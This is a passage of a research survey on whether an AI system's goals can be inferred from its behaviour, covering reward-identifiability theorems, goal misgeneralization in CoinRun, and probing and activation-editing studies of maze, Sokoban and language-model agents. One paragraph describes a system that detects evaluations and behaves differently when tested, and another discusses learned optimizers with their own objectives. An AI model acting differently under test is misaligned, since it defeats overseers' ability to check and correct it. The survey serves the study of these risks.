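Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish two reasons why behaviour fails to identify a reward. They call one representational unidentifiability. An agent with rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 in four states makes the same choices in every environment as an agent with rewards of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. The difference matters no more than the choice between dollars and cents. They also put constant rewards in this category. Any behaviour is optimal for a constant reward,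 so no experiment can rule one out. They therefore require a method to identify the reward only if it isn't constant.

Experimental unidentifiability arises when the experimenter hasn't tried the right environments. In one example, an agent in a grid with walls always takes a shortest path to a square x. This behaviour is consistent with a reward only at x, but also with a smaller reward at another square, y, which the agent collects whenever y lies on a shortest path to x. Changing the walls can show which is true. In one new layout, the agent's route shows that y has some value. In another, the agent goes to y when x is at least 11 steps away and y is at most four, which shows roughly how the two values compare.

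Amin and Singh prove that an experimenter who can choose any transition probabilities can identify an optimal agent's reward to any desired precision. The experimenter first finds the best state by pairing off the states and letting the agent choose between the two in each pair, as in a knockout tournament, and then finds the worst state in the same way. In every remaining state, the experimenter offers the agent a choice between staying there and a gamble between the worst state and the best. The odds at which the agent switches give the value of that state. Each experiment tests many states at once, so with 100 states, seven experiments find the best, seven more find the worst, and another seven determine all the other values to within 1% of the range.

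Observing behaviour in a single environment can leave a large error in the inferred rewards. Amin and Singh simulated agents in a 10-by-10 grid in which one square was worth 10, five were worth 1 and the rest nothing. They tried 100 random mazes, each with several settings of a standard method for inferring rewards. Even with the best combination of maze and settings, the estimate for at least one square was wrong by more than 5 on average.

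These results would be encouraging for goal attribution if a network always made the best choice for its goal and knew how each new environment works. But those are the assumptions most in doubt when the network is in environments unlike those it was trained in.

### The planner as a second unknown

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop the assumption that the agent is optimal. They ask how a machine could infer what a person wants, and suppose that it already knows her entire policy and her environment. It can predict everything she does, so it would learn nothing more by watching her. A perfect theory of generalization would let us predict a network's behaviour just as completely. They write about people, but their theorems apply to any policy of the kind they define.

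A planner, in their terms, is any function p that takes a reward R and returns a policy. It contains all of the agent's rationality, and also its biases, its limited foresight and its false beliefs. A planner and a reward are compatible with an observed policy π if p(R) = π. Their first theorem has two parts:

- For every policy π and every reward R, there is a planner p such that p(R) = π.
- For every planner p and every policy π that it can produce, there is a reward R such that p(R) = π.

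The first part holds because one possible planner returns π whatever the reward. The second part just restates what it means for p to be able to produce π. So if we know the whole policy but nothing about the planner, we can't rule out any reward.

Researchers already explain the same choices in different ways, so the problem isn't limited to examples that may look contrived, such as a planner that ignores its reward. Rawat and Rust show that the standard models in economics and machine learning lead to the same formula for choice probabilities. Economists typically assume that people always take the best option, and that their choices look random because observers can't see everything that affects them. In the machine learning models, the agent has a preference for choosing at random. Because the probabilities are the same under both explanations, no record of the choices could show which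 one is correct.

### Why simplicity doesn't settle it

The obvious remedy is Occam's razor, which tells us to prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann show that this doesn't help, using three unnatural pairs. They define R_π as the reward that gives 1 for whatever action the policy takes and 0 for any other action. The pairs are:

- (p_π, 0): a planner that always returns π, with a reward of zero everywhere.
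- (p_g, R_π): a greedy planner, which takes the action with the highest immediate reward, with R_π.
- (−p_g, −R_π): an anti-greedy planner, which takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, with the negative of R_π.

All three produce exactly the observed policy. Their simplicity follows from an argument about Kolmogorov complexity, or shortest program length:

1. Any compatible pair gives us the policy if we apply the planner to the reward. So no compatible pair can be much simpler than the policy itself.
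2. Given the policy, a few extra lines of code are enough to build any of the three unnatural pairs. So none of them is much more complex than the policy.
3. Therefore no compatible pair, including the one we would consider correct, is much simpler than these three.

A similar argument applies to opposite goals. Let −p be the planner that treats any reward as planner p would treat its negative. If p and a reward R are compatible with a policy, so are −p and −R, and describing the second pair takes only a few more lines of code. Simplicity therefore can't reliably distinguish an agent that competently pursues a goal from one that has the opposite goal and always chooses the wrong actions for it.

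Whether an addition takes only a few lines depends on the programming language. One could invent a language in which the correct pair has the code "0" and every other pair needs an enormous program. Armstrong and Mindermann restrict their claims to "reasonable" languages, in which these additions take little code. Even then, one pair may be slightly shorter than another, and a simplicity prior would give it a higher probability. But that difference would come partly from our choice of language, and a different reasonable language might reverse it.

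They also argue that the pair we would consider correct for a person is much more complex than the unnatural ones, because it would have to specify the exact size of every bias, including why an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. They present this only as a conjecture, and it may not hold for networks. For the mouse in a grid with walls, the shortest description of the policy may well be a goal combined with a world model and a search for the shortest route. The natural pair would then be about as simple as the unnatural ones, since the planner p_π would contain the same search and goal. Occam's razor would no longer count against the natural pair, but it still wouldn't select it.

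Taking running time into account doesn't help much either. Applying the greedy planner to R_π is wasteful, because a program has to run the policy once for every possible action. But the planner that ignores its reward needs no more time than the policy does, and a greedy planner that can read the reward's code could find the policy inside it and run it only once. Another proposal is to require the planner and the reward to be similarly complex. This would exclude all three unnatural pairs, but Armstrong and Mindermann point out that one could use the first pair in some states and the second in the others, dividing the complexity between planner and reward in any proportion.

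The ambiguity matters most to someone who acts on a guess about the goal. Suppose a robot tries to help an agent whose reward it can't identify. Armstrong and Mindermann apply a result that Tom Everitt and others proved in 2017. Whatever policy π the robot follows,

max_R Reg(π, R) ≥ ½ · max_{π′, R} Reg(π′, R).

Reg(π, R) is the regret of π if the true reward is R. So for some reward, the robot's regret is at least half of the worst regret that any policy could have. For example, suppose the robot must choose between two doors, one worth 1 and the other −1, without knowing which is which. If it picks one and is wrong, its regret is 2. If it tosses a coin, its average regret is 1 whichever door is better, so hedging achieves the bound here. The bound covers every possible reward, however implausible. A robot with justified views about which rewards are likely could do better on average, but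 it couldn't get those views from the policy alone.

### Four explanations of an agent that runs right

Consider an agent that always runs right, wherever the coin is. The following explanations all fit its policy perfectly.

| Explanation | What the agent wants | What it believes about the coin | How it chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong goal | To reach the right end | The truth | Well |
| Indifference | Nothing | Anything | It moves right regardless of its reward |
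| Reversed goal | To stay away from the right end | The truth | It takes the worst action by its own standard |
| Mistaken belief | To get the coin | That the coin is at the right end | Well |

Few people would take indifference or the reversed goal seriously, although both are consistent with the policy. The mistaken belief is a more serious alternative. Under this explanation, the agent has the goal its designers intended and pursues it sensibly, and what looked like a failure of goals is an error about where the coin is.

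In the corridor version of CoinRun, where the agent can only go left or right, wrong goals and mistaken beliefs can replace each other. Let the coin be worth v, let reaching the right end be worth an additional w, and let q be the agent's confidence that the coin is on the right. Moving right then has an expected value of w + qv, and moving left has (1 − q)v. The agent moves right if

w > (1 − 2q)v.

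If the coin is on the left and the agent knows it, q is 0, so w must be greater than v, meaning that the agent cares more about the right end than about the coin. If q is 0.9, w need only be greater than −0.8v, so the agent might dislike the right end. We learn from the move only that w and q satisfy the inequality.

Armstrong and Mindermann give a similar example with a poker player called Alice. She holds a full house, and her opponent Bob can beat it only with one particular pair of cards. He is very unlikely to have them, but he has been playing with great confidence. Alice calls. She may want the money and judge Bob's hand by the odds, or she may want to flatter him by losing and judge his hand by his confidence. The two goals are exact opposites here, but combined with different beliefs they lead to the same action. Armstrong and Mindermann write a short program for each version of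 Alice, and anyone who reads the code can see which is which. They add that with a real person we could also watch what she does when she knows Bob's cards. But then we would be relying on many assumptions about people that we normally take for granted.

The CoinRun agent could conceivably believe that the coin is at the right end of the level even while the coin is visible somewhere else. Training never required the agent to find the coin separately from the end of the level, so it may not recognise the object on the screen as the thing it is looking for. But an agent that wants the coin and finds none at the end should search elsewhere, and the agents that Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues watched kept jumping against the wall. To keep this explanation, we would have to add a belief that the coin is just beyond the wall. That belief would also explain why agents ran through the permeable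 wall, but each addition makes the explanation longer and less useful for prediction.

### Does the capability test tell them apart?

Whether an agent has a wrong goal or a mistaken belief affects which remedy will work. In a system like the one Ngo and colleagues imagine, where prediction and scoring are separate, better predictions would correct a mistaken belief and send the agent to the coin. If the agent had a wrong goal, better predictions would only help it reach the right-hand end of the level more efficiently.

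Shah and colleagues separate goal misgeneralization from incompetence by asking whether quick tuning would enable a model to achieve the intended goal. Suppose we briefly tune the CoinRun agent on levels with displaced coins and it soon starts collecting them. The agent may always have been able to reach the coins, and tuning changed its goal. Or its goal may always have been to collect the coins, and tuning corrected its belief about where they are. Both explanations predict that tuning will work quickly, so its success doesn't show which is right. Under both, the agent's behaviour before tuning is also inconsistent with the intended goal and consistent with another one. Their definition would therefore count the mistaken belief as goal misgeneralization.

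If tuning took very long because the network could hardly detect coins, the test would instead classify the failure as one of capability. So the test separates errors that are quick to correct from those that are slow to correct, and either kind could be a false belief or a wrong goal. A more informative experiment would change the agent's information without rewarding any new behaviour, for instance by improving only the component that predicts outcomes. That is feasible if the system has such a component, but the CoinRun agent has no obvious one.

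Outside simple games, it is hard to distinguish goals from capabilities. Hadshar (2023), in *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI*, mentions a system that learns from photographs to classify tumours as malignant if there is a ruler next to them, and then fails on more varied photographs. We could say that its goal is to detect rulers, that it falsely believes rulers are a sign of cancer, or that it can't recognise malignant tumours. Hadshar also quotes an interview with the AI safety researcher Victoria Krakovna about the known examples of goal misgeneralization. Krakovna says that researchers can present these systems as having learned the wrong goal, but "we can't actually say that it has learned a goal", because they may just be following a bad heuristic.

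Hadshar also considers the possibility that what happens inside the system doesn't matter, because a sufficiently capable system that behaves as though it had the wrong goal is misaligned for practical purposes. This seems right only until someone modifies the system or corrects its beliefs, as with the search program and the lookup table.

### What further assumptions can achieve

The usual solution is to assume that the agent is nearly rational and makes only random mistakes, which are rarer the more reward they lose. An agent indifferent between all outcomes would then choose at random, and an agent with the reversed goal would usually move left, so neither explanation fits an agent that always runs right. This assumption doesn't exclude an agent that is rewarded simply for each action it takes. We can exclude that agent by allowing only rewards for outcomes, as Amin and Singh do when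 they assign rewards to states.

If a person makes the same mistake every time, the method wrongly implies that she wanted the result. Networks can easily make such systematic mistakes off-distribution, where one misleading feature may affect every decision in the same way. Assuming near-rationality also doesn't rule out the mistaken belief, because an agent can choose rationally based on false information. We could also assume that the agent's beliefs are true, but that assumption is least reliable when the test levels differ from the training levels.

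Experimenters can also choose the test environments. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning (2017)* notes that most earlier work aimed to reproduce behaviour in a fixed environment, and it uses several tasks to resolve the ambiguity. In CoinRun, testing with coins on both sides of the agent rules out the goal of getting the coin, if the agent knows where the coin is. But more environments don't remove the ambiguity that Armstrong and Mindermann describe, because they assume we already know the complete policy. That policy includes what the agent does in every state of its environment, and we can build every possible test into that environment.

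A system that can recognise a test poses a separate difficulty. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models (2026)* argues that results on identifying rewards typically assume the agent's policy doesn't depend on how the data is collected. If a system behaves differently when it detects an evaluation, a finite number of tests may not be enough to identify its objective. A complete theory of generalization would avoid this particular problem because it would also predict what the system does when nobody is testing it.

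Another approach considers only planners with imperfections from a specific list, and infers the agent's imperfections and preferences together. Armstrong and Mindermann cite work by Owain Evans and colleagues that does this for short-sighted planning and for a tendency to give too much weight to immediate rewards. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent (2026)* likewise cites evidence that modelling people's uncertainty or their mistakes can improve inferences about what they want. This approach can handle systematic errors on the list, but it may treat any other error as a preference. Psychologists have spent decades compiling such a list for people, but it is much less clear what belongs on one for neural networks.

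Finally, we can use what we know about the system's design and training. The designers of the flight assistant wrote its planner, so only the reward was unknown. For most networks, we know the training process but not the planner. We might then interpret the network as acting rationally for the conditions in which it learned. Armstrong and Mindermann discuss a similar idea about people, that an apparent bias may have been the best use of limited computation in our ancestors' environment. They object that this assumes people's goals roughly match what evolution selected for.

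In CoinRun, this idea supports the interpretation that the agent has a mistaken belief. Running right is an excellent way to get the coin in the training levels, so the agent would count as a coin-seeker that wrongly expects the test levels to be the same. But one could describe almost any agent that did well in training as pursuing the training reward under outdated beliefs. Goal misgeneralization would then be impossible by definition whenever the designers had rewarded the right thing. An account that uses training history as evidence about goals must therefore allow a system to learn a goal other than the one its designers rewarded.

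Armstrong and Mindermann call the assumptions we need "normative", and compare their result to David Hume's claim that we can't derive what ought to be from what is. They note that people often agree about what someone wants and when that person is being irrational, and infer that people must share such assumptions. A bridge principle for networks has to include an assumption of this kind, and their theorem shows that a better description of the policy can't supply it.

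### Predicting new behaviour from a known goal

Suppose we have solved this problem, and know both what a system wants and that it pursues this goal optimally. We don't know its complete policy, so we want to use the goal to predict what it will do in a new environment, which is where a goal attribution ought to be most useful. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) show in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* that the prediction may still fail, because we don't know the system's world model.

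Bellot and colleagues represent a world model as a structural causal model, in which every variable is a function of other variables and of hidden factors. An intervention sets one variable to a fixed value and leaves the other functions unchanged. The system chooses the decision with the highest expected utility according to its own model. That model may differ from reality, but Bellot and colleagues assume that the system is grounded in its training environment, which means that its model gives the correct probabilities for what follows each possible decision there.

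Many world models can meet this condition and still disagree about a new environment. The system is weakly predictable there if we can rule out at least one decision because it would be suboptimal under every world model that fits the data. It is strongly predictable if we can rule out every decision except one. If there are only two options, the definitions are equivalent.

Theorem 1 states exactly when we can rule out a decision after an intervention. The idea is to compare the worst case for one decision with the best case for another. Suppose that utility Y is 1 for success and 0 for failure, and that an intervention will fix a variable Z at the value z. The system has no other information about the case. If it makes decision d, its expected utility is between

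P_d(Z = z, Y = 1) and P_d(Z = z, Y = 1) + P_d(Z ≠ z).

Here P_d is the probability in training when the system makes decision d. For cases in which Z already had the value z, both limits use the actual outcome. The training data don't show what would have happened in the other cases if Z had been changed to z, so the lower limit counts them as failures and the upper limit counts them as successes. We can rule out a decision if its upper limit is below another decision's lower limit. If we can't, there are two world models that fit the data, and the decision is best in only one of them.

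### One set of data, two best treatments

Bellot and colleagues illustrate this with a medical AI that chooses between treatment 0 and treatment 1. Blood pressure, coded as 0 or 1, affects whether the treatment works. They ask what the AI will choose for patients who also take a second drug that fixes blood pressure at 1.

The example has five equally common types of patient, which nobody can tell apart. Each pair of numbers in the table gives the outcomes under treatment 0 and treatment 1, where 1 is a success.

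| Patient type | Blood pressure variable in training | Outcomes in training | Model A, with the second drug | Model B, with the second drug |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0, 1 | 0, 0 | 1, 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |
| Average | 0.4 | 0.4, 0.6 | 0.2, 0.8 | 0.8, 0.4 |

Both models reproduce the training data perfectly. They match on types 1 and 4, because the second drug doesn't change the blood pressure variable for those patients, but differ on the other three types. According to model A, treatment 1 works for 80% of patients who take the drug, and treatment 0 for 20%. According to model B, treatment 1 works for 40%, and treatment 0 for 80%. An AI with model A therefore chooses treatment 1, and an AI with model B chooses treatment 0, although both have the same goal and have learned everything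 about the effects of the treatments in training.

Theorem 1 gives the range of success rates consistent with the data. In 40% of all cases, the blood pressure variable was already 1 and treatment 1 succeeded. In another 60%, the variable was 0. Treatment 1's success rate with the second drug is therefore between 0.4 and 1. For treatment 0, the rate is between 0.2 and 0.8. These ranges overlap, so we can't rule out the AI choosing either treatment. Suppose instead that the variable had been 1 for 90% of patients, and that the share of all cases with both that value and a success had been 80% for treatment 1 and 10% for treatment 0. The ranges would then be 0.8 to 0.9 for treatment 1 and 0.1 to 0.2 for treatment 0, and we could be sure that the AI would choose treatment 1.

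The same reasoning applies to the corridor version of CoinRun. Suppose we know that the agent wants the coin, and that the coin was on the left in 2% of training levels. If we then fix the coin on the left, the lower limit for moving left is 0.02 and the upper limit for moving right is 0.98, so we can't rule out that the agent moves right. Yet in the real game, Langosco and colleagues found that displacing the coin in 2% of levels made the failure much rarer. The theorem allows for every world model that fits the data, including strange ones in which a hidden feature of the level determines both where the coin is and which direction leads to success. Training presumably doesn't favour all of these models equally. If we also knew that the agent treats the coin's position as independent of everything hidden, those 2% of levels would be enough to predict that it goes left.

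### Looser assumptions and better data

Real systems are unlikely to meet these assumptions exactly, so Bellot and colleagues relax them. Their results are about the preference gap, which is the expected utility of one treatment minus that of the other, according to the AI's model. Each number below is a lower limit on this gap, so a positive number would mean that the AI is certain to prefer the treatment named at the top of the column.

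| What we assume about the medical AI | Treatment 1 over treatment 0 | Treatment 0 over treatment 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Known utility, exact grounding | −0.4 | −0.8 |
| Known utility, grounding only approximate | −0.55 | −0.88 |
| Utility is a proxy for the one we observe | −0.64 | −0.82 |
| New population, in which the blood pressure variable is 1 for 90% | −0.55 | −1 |
| A change of an unknown kind | −1 | −1 |

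In the second row, the AI's probabilities may differ from the true ones by up to 0.1 on a standard measure of distance. Bellot and colleagues also consider an AI that distinguishes between two options only if the difference between them exceeds a threshold. To rule out a decision, we would then need a difference above that threshold, not just above zero.

The row on proxies is the most relevant to goal misgeneralization. The AI pursues its own idea of a patient's health instead of the measurement its designers intended. We know only that, in the training environment, whenever the intended measurement indicates success, the AI's version does too with a probability of at least 0.9. We needn't know how the two are related in the new environment. The limits are somewhat weaker than with a known utility, but they still exclude some possibilities. If we knew nothing about how the proxy relates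 to the intended measurement, both limits would be −1 and we could learn nothing from behaviour about what the AI will choose.

The same happens if the AI learns that something has changed but nobody specifies how. Bellot and colleagues prove that no amount of data from the original environment can then rule out any decision. Knowing how common each blood pressure value is in the new population helps, as the fourth row shows. The formula behind that row doesn't always give the tightest possible limits, so the AI may be more predictable than these numbers suggest.

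Observing the system in several environments can narrow the range further. Suppose an intervention will fix both blood pressure and diet. Data from patients whose diet is already fixed may raise the lower limit for one treatment or reduce the upper limit for the other, and we can use whichever data give the tightest value for each limit. Assumptions about causes can also narrow the range. If a measured variable accounts for any hidden connection between blood pressure and recovery, and the AI's model reflects this, the limits are strictly tighter than those in the first row.

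Some questions about a system's intentions remain open even in the training environment. Bellot and colleagues consider whether an AI believes its decisions are fair, in the sense that a person would have done equally well if they had belonged to another group. If utility is between 0 and 1, the difference in utility the AI expects between the two cases could lie anywhere in a range of width 1 that always includes zero. So observing the AI's decisions and their results can never show that it intends to be unfair, or that it believes its decisions are close to fair. To answer that question, we would need evidence about the AI's world model that its behaviour doesn't provide.

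## Goals defined by internal representations or training history

On a representational view, a system has a goal if some internal state represents an outcome and steers the system's actions towards it. So a program that searches for a route to the cheese and a lookup table that stores every move may differ in whether they have a goal, even if they behave identically in every maze. Researchers look for such an internal state by recording and altering a network's activations, the numbers its units compute while it processes an input. Other accounts identify a system's goal from what its training reinforced.

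### Objectives inside a network

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) defines an optimizer as a system that searches internally through possible outputs, plans or policies for ones that score high on an objective it explicitly represents. Training is an optimizer in this sense because it searches through parameter settings. The network it finds may also run its own search. The paper calls such a network a mesa-optimizer ("mesa" as the opposite of "meta") and the objective of that search the mesa-objective.

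Whether something is an optimizer therefore depends on the algorithm it runs, and we can't tell from its behaviour. A bottle cap keeps water in the bottle because its designer searched for a way to do that, but nothing in the cap does any searching. In Hubinger and colleagues' terms, the cap has a purpose but no goal. The CoinRun agent's purpose is likewise to collect coins, and whether it has any goal depends on how it computes its moves.

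Hubinger et al. contrast the mesa-objective with the behavioural objective, which is what perfect inverse reinforcement learning would recover from a system's actions. Even a brick has a trivial behavioural objective, which is to do whatever it does. They expect an optimizer to have a more informative one, because its search selects actions that serve its mesa-objective. But they acknowledge that this is an assumption, and that it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for a system to have a coherent objective.

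For a policy to have goals, Ngo and colleagues require only that it consistently choose its behaviour by predicting whether it will lead to favoured outcomes. Their example is PlaNet, an agent whose three learned components estimate the current state of the environment, predict how actions will change that state, and predict rewards. Before each move, PlaNet generates many sequences of actions, predicts the states each would lead to, and adds up the predicted rewards. If the reward component has learned to represent desirable outcomes reliably, those outcomes count as PlaNet's goals. PlaNet's designers built this structure, so we know which component to examine.

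The CoinRun agent is harder to examine because its training was model-free, meaning its designers gave it no separate component for predicting consequences. Such a network might still represent outcomes and plans somewhere in its parameters and activations. Ngo and colleagues consider it an important open question to what extent existing networks do this.

### Four tests for a represented goal

Suppose we suspect that a network in a maze represents the cheese's location as its goal. Four findings would support this, each more strongly than the one before:

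- **Decoding:** we can read the cheese's location from the network's activations.
- **Use:** interfering with those activations changes what the network does.
- **Redirection:** writing a different location into the activations sends the mouse there.
- **Competence:** after the edit, the mouse still finds its way round the walls to the new location.

Decoding the cheese's location from the network's activations is weak evidence, because the cheese is visible on the screen and any activations that preserve the picture will contain its location. Showing that the network uses this information is also inconclusive, since damage to almost any important part of a network changes its behaviour. Redirecting the mouse by editing the activations is better evidence, because we have to predict the new behaviour in advance, but the edit may simply have forced the next move. If the mouse takes new detours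 to reach the new location, the rest of the network must be steering it towards whatever location those activations specify. This resembles William James's test of whether Romeo finds a way around a wall to reach Juliet, except that we move the target instead of adding an obstacle.

### What researchers can decode

Some of the clearest results come from Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto target squares. The player can't pull a box, so one push may make the level unsolvable. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied an agent that performs several rounds of computation before each move and keeps an internal grid that matches the board. They used probes, small classifiers that predict a fact from a network's activations.

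For each square, one set of probes predicted the direction from which the agent would next step onto it, and another predicted the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. Either prediction could also be "never". The picture of the board doesn't directly show these future moves. Each probe used only the 32 activations for a single square in one layer, but the probes did far better than similar ones that used the raw observation.

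Together, the predictions usually formed connected paths from boxes to targets. Bush and colleagues saw these paths grow forwards from boxes and backwards from targets, and the agent replace a route that turned out to be blocked. When they made the agent wait five steps before moving, the decoded plans became more accurate during the wait, as we would expect if the agent were using the extra time to plan.

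Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, read a similar agent's plans without probes. The agent's internal state consists of 96 channels, each a grid with one activation per square. In many channels, a high activation on a square means that the agent will push a box from that square in a particular direction. They found 59 channels that hold parts of a plan. Another eight mainly mark the locations of targets, boxes or the agent, and 21 showed no pattern they could identify.

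The evidence for language models is weaker. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, gave OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B text maps of grids and asked it to walk to a goal square, one move at a time. They used five grid sizes, from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15, and six wall densities. They generated ten grids for each combination of size and density, and the model attempted each grid ten times.

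The model chose optimal moves less often as the task became harder. On average, 97.3% of its moves were optimal in the smallest grids and 78.7% in the largest. The figure was 100% in grids without walls and 66.6% in full mazes. Rotating or reflecting a grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference. The model therefore seems to respond to the structure of the task rather than to incidental features of the map.

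The model showed a bias towards picking up keys, even when they were useless. When a locked door blocked the way, it fetched the key and reached the goal in every trial. When Arghal and colleagues removed the door, the key became useless, but the model still picked it up in 17% of trials. Of the few non-optimal moves it made in these grids, 75% went towards the key. In another set of grids, two equally short routes led to the goal, and one contained a useless key. The model picked up the key in 67.3% of trials. It reached the goal in 71.4% of trials, compared with 75.5% in the same grids without a key.

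Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model learned to associate keys with progress in games, and that this association conflicts with the task in the prompt. We could also describe the bias as a weak second goal of collecting keys. The behavioural results fit both descriptions.

They then trained probes to reconstruct the map from the model's activations just before it began its written reasoning. The probes classified each square as containing the agent, the goal, a wall or open floor. A small neural network classified about 70% of squares correctly. On 11-by-11 grids it reached 75.7%, compared with only 39.1% for a linear probe. This gap is a reason for caution, because a more powerful probe can compute more of the map itself instead of reading it from the activations. The decoded maps placed the goal less than two squares from its true position on average, but were poor at showing walls.

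Accuracy in decoding the map fell from 75% before the model's reasoning to 60% after it, while accuracy in decoding the next move rose from 41.5% to 66.5%. Arghal and colleagues take this as a sign that reasoning shifts the model's representations from the layout of the grid to the choice of an action.

They used the decoded maps to examine whether the model's errors come from mistaken beliefs. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong in the real grid would have been right in the decoded one. But in an open grid, two of the four possible moves usually bring the agent closer to the goal, so many mistakes would count as right by chance even if the decoded map were badly wrong. The real grid also accounted for slightly more of the model's moves overall than the decoded grid. The result is some evidence, but not strong evidence, that the model acts sensibly on an imprecise picture of its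 surroundings.

### Whether the network uses what we decode

An early result from CoinRun shows how decoding can mislead. The agent's training uses a policy, which chooses moves, and a value estimator, which predicts future reward and guides the policy's learning. Langosco and colleagues compared the estimator's output on 950 images from different stages of levels, with and without a visible coin. The estimates were much higher at the end of the level, and the coin made no discernible difference. A method for finding the most influential parts of the image highlighted the end wall at least as strongly as the coin.

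The policy ran through the end wall whenever the wall was permeable. If it had been pursuing what the value estimator rated highest, it should have stopped at the wall or come back. Someone looking for a represented goal might well have picked the wall based on the estimator, so two parts of the same system suggested different goals. The estimator plays no part in choosing moves after training, so the agent doesn't act on the preference we can decode from it.

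The plans in the Sokoban agents influence behaviour. Taufeeque and colleagues erased what the 59 plan channels carried over from one step to the next, but let the network recompute them from the current observation. This caused a 57.6% drop in the share of levels the agent solved. Doing the same to the other 37 channels caused a drop of only 10.5%. The number of channels doesn't fully explain the difference, because erasing a random 37 of the plan channels still caused a drop of 41.3%.

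In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) looked for a goal instead of a plan in one of the networks that Langosco and colleagues had trained to find cheese in mazes. In training, the cheese was always in the 5-by-5 area at the top right. When the cheese is elsewhere, the network sometimes goes to it and sometimes heads for the top-right corner.

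Mini and colleagues found 11 channels, out of 128 at a layer halfway through the network, whose activations were highest at the cheese's location. They replaced the activations in these channels with ones from another maze, then checked the network's preferred move at the square where the routes to the cheese and the corner separate. The preferred move changed in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, but in only 11% when it was in the same place. So the channels affect the choice mainly by tracking the cheese, although they also have some other influence.

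In a similar experiment on their language model, Arghal and colleagues replaced activations with ones from a grid in which the agent or the goal was somewhere else. At the positions in the text where their probes had worked, changing a single layer had no effect. The model's choices shifted only when they changed every layer at once, either at the text that describes the grid or just before the answer. Replacing everything the model has computed about the description is close to giving it a different grid, so the shift is weak evidence about which internal states, if any, represent the goal. Arghal and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't established a causal link between the maps and the model's behaviour.

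### Redirecting a network without breaking it

Mini and colleagues could change where the maze network went by editing a single activation out of 32,768. They set it to a high value at a location of their choice, and the network often went to that part of the maze and ignored the real cheese. The method worked less well for locations far from the path to the top-right corner.

They measured each edit's success by taking the geometric mean of the move probabilities along the direct path to the chosen square, so that long paths didn't automatically score lower. In 13-by-13 mazes, the average score was 0.647 when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all 11. Moving the real cheese worked better than either edit, so other parts of the network must also track the cheese.

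The network had to follow the maze's corridors to reach the chosen square, so at least some of its competence survived the edit. It is less clear that the edit changed a goal. Like a decoy that misleads a hunter, the edit may have changed where the network registers the cheese without changing its tendency to go to cheese.

Another of their experiments supports this reading. They calculated a "cheese vector", the difference between the network's activations with and without cheese in the maze. Subtracting it made the network much less likely to go to the cheese, and often had the same effect as hiding the cheese from the network. Adding it made no difference, though we might expect it to increase the attraction if the vector measured how strongly the cheese attracts the network. A similar vector for the top-right corner had an effect only when they added it.

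Mini and colleagues conclude that the network has several goals and that the situation determines which one it pursues. Using three distances in the maze, they predicted with 82.4% accuracy whether it would reach the cheese, compared with 71.4% for always guessing that it would. The straight-line distance to the cheese mattered even after they accounted for the number of steps. The network could instead be described as having a single policy in which cheese has more influence when it looks close. Choosing between these descriptions is like choosing between "reach the right end" and "move right" in CoinRun.

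In Sokoban, the edits with the highest success rates are the least informative. Taufeeque and colleagues made their agent take a different move in 99.7% of cases by editing the channels that pass the next action to the output, but this only forces a move. Editing the channels that hold planned box movements worked in 86.3% of cases, though success was still measured on single moves.

Bush and colleagues set a stricter standard. They built levels in which either the agent or a box could take a short route or a long one. They edited the activations so that the probes' "never" label applied to the short route, and added the direction that begins the long one. An edit succeeded only if the agent then solved the level by the long route. Depending on the layer, between 90.1% and 98.8% of edits succeeded for walking routes, and between 56.2% and 80.6% for box routes. Edits of similar size with random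 probes succeeded about 30% of the time for walking routes and between 4% and 32% for box routes.

These edits changed a whole course of action, and the agent still finished the puzzle. Both routes end with every box on a target, so the edits changed only how the agent got there. To redirect the goal, someone would have to change which squares the network represents as targets and see whether the agent pushes boxes there.

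Taufeeque and colleagues describe how the plans form, which suggests where to look. The network starts path segments at boxes and targets, then extends them using weights that encode how each move changes a position. Obstacles produce negative activations, which spread back along a path and remove its last few steps. When two segments conflict, the stronger one suppresses the weaker.

It is debatable whether this network meets Hubinger and colleagues' definition of an optimizer, and Ngo and colleagues' definition fits it better. The network does something like a search, but the goal of getting boxes onto targets seems to lie partly in the weights that start paths at target squares, rather than in a separate objective that scores finished plans.

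One further edit comes close to separating a planner from a goal. Taufeeque and colleagues got an agent trained only on 10-by-10 boards to solve a 40-by-40 level by multiplying the weights that extend paths by 1.4. This improved the agent's long-distance planning without changing its goal. In Armstrong and Mindermann's example of simulated poker players, the planner and goal could be distinguished from the code but not from the policy. Studies like Taufeeque and colleagues' begin to provide that kind of evidence for trained networks.

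### The coin or the right end

All four tests assume that we know what the internal state represents. Suppose a state in the CoinRun agent is active whenever the coin is near. In training, the coin was always at the right end of the level, so the state was also active whenever the right end was near. We need some reason to say that the state represents the coin and not the right end.

Philosophers have long tried to explain what makes a mental state about one thing rather than another. Informational theories, such as Fred Dretske's, start from the idea that a state represents what it reliably indicates, as smoke indicates fire. In the training levels, the CoinRun state indicates the coin, the right end and the end wall, all with certainty, so this idea doesn't determine which of them the state represents.

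The standard example is a frog that snaps at any small dark moving thing. In a pond, most such things are flies, but the frog will also snap at a pellet rolled past it. Some state in its brain triggers the snap. If that state represents whatever sets it off, it represents pellets as well as flies, and the frog didn't make a mistake when it swallowed the pellet. Accounts of representation and accounts of goals both need to allow for error.

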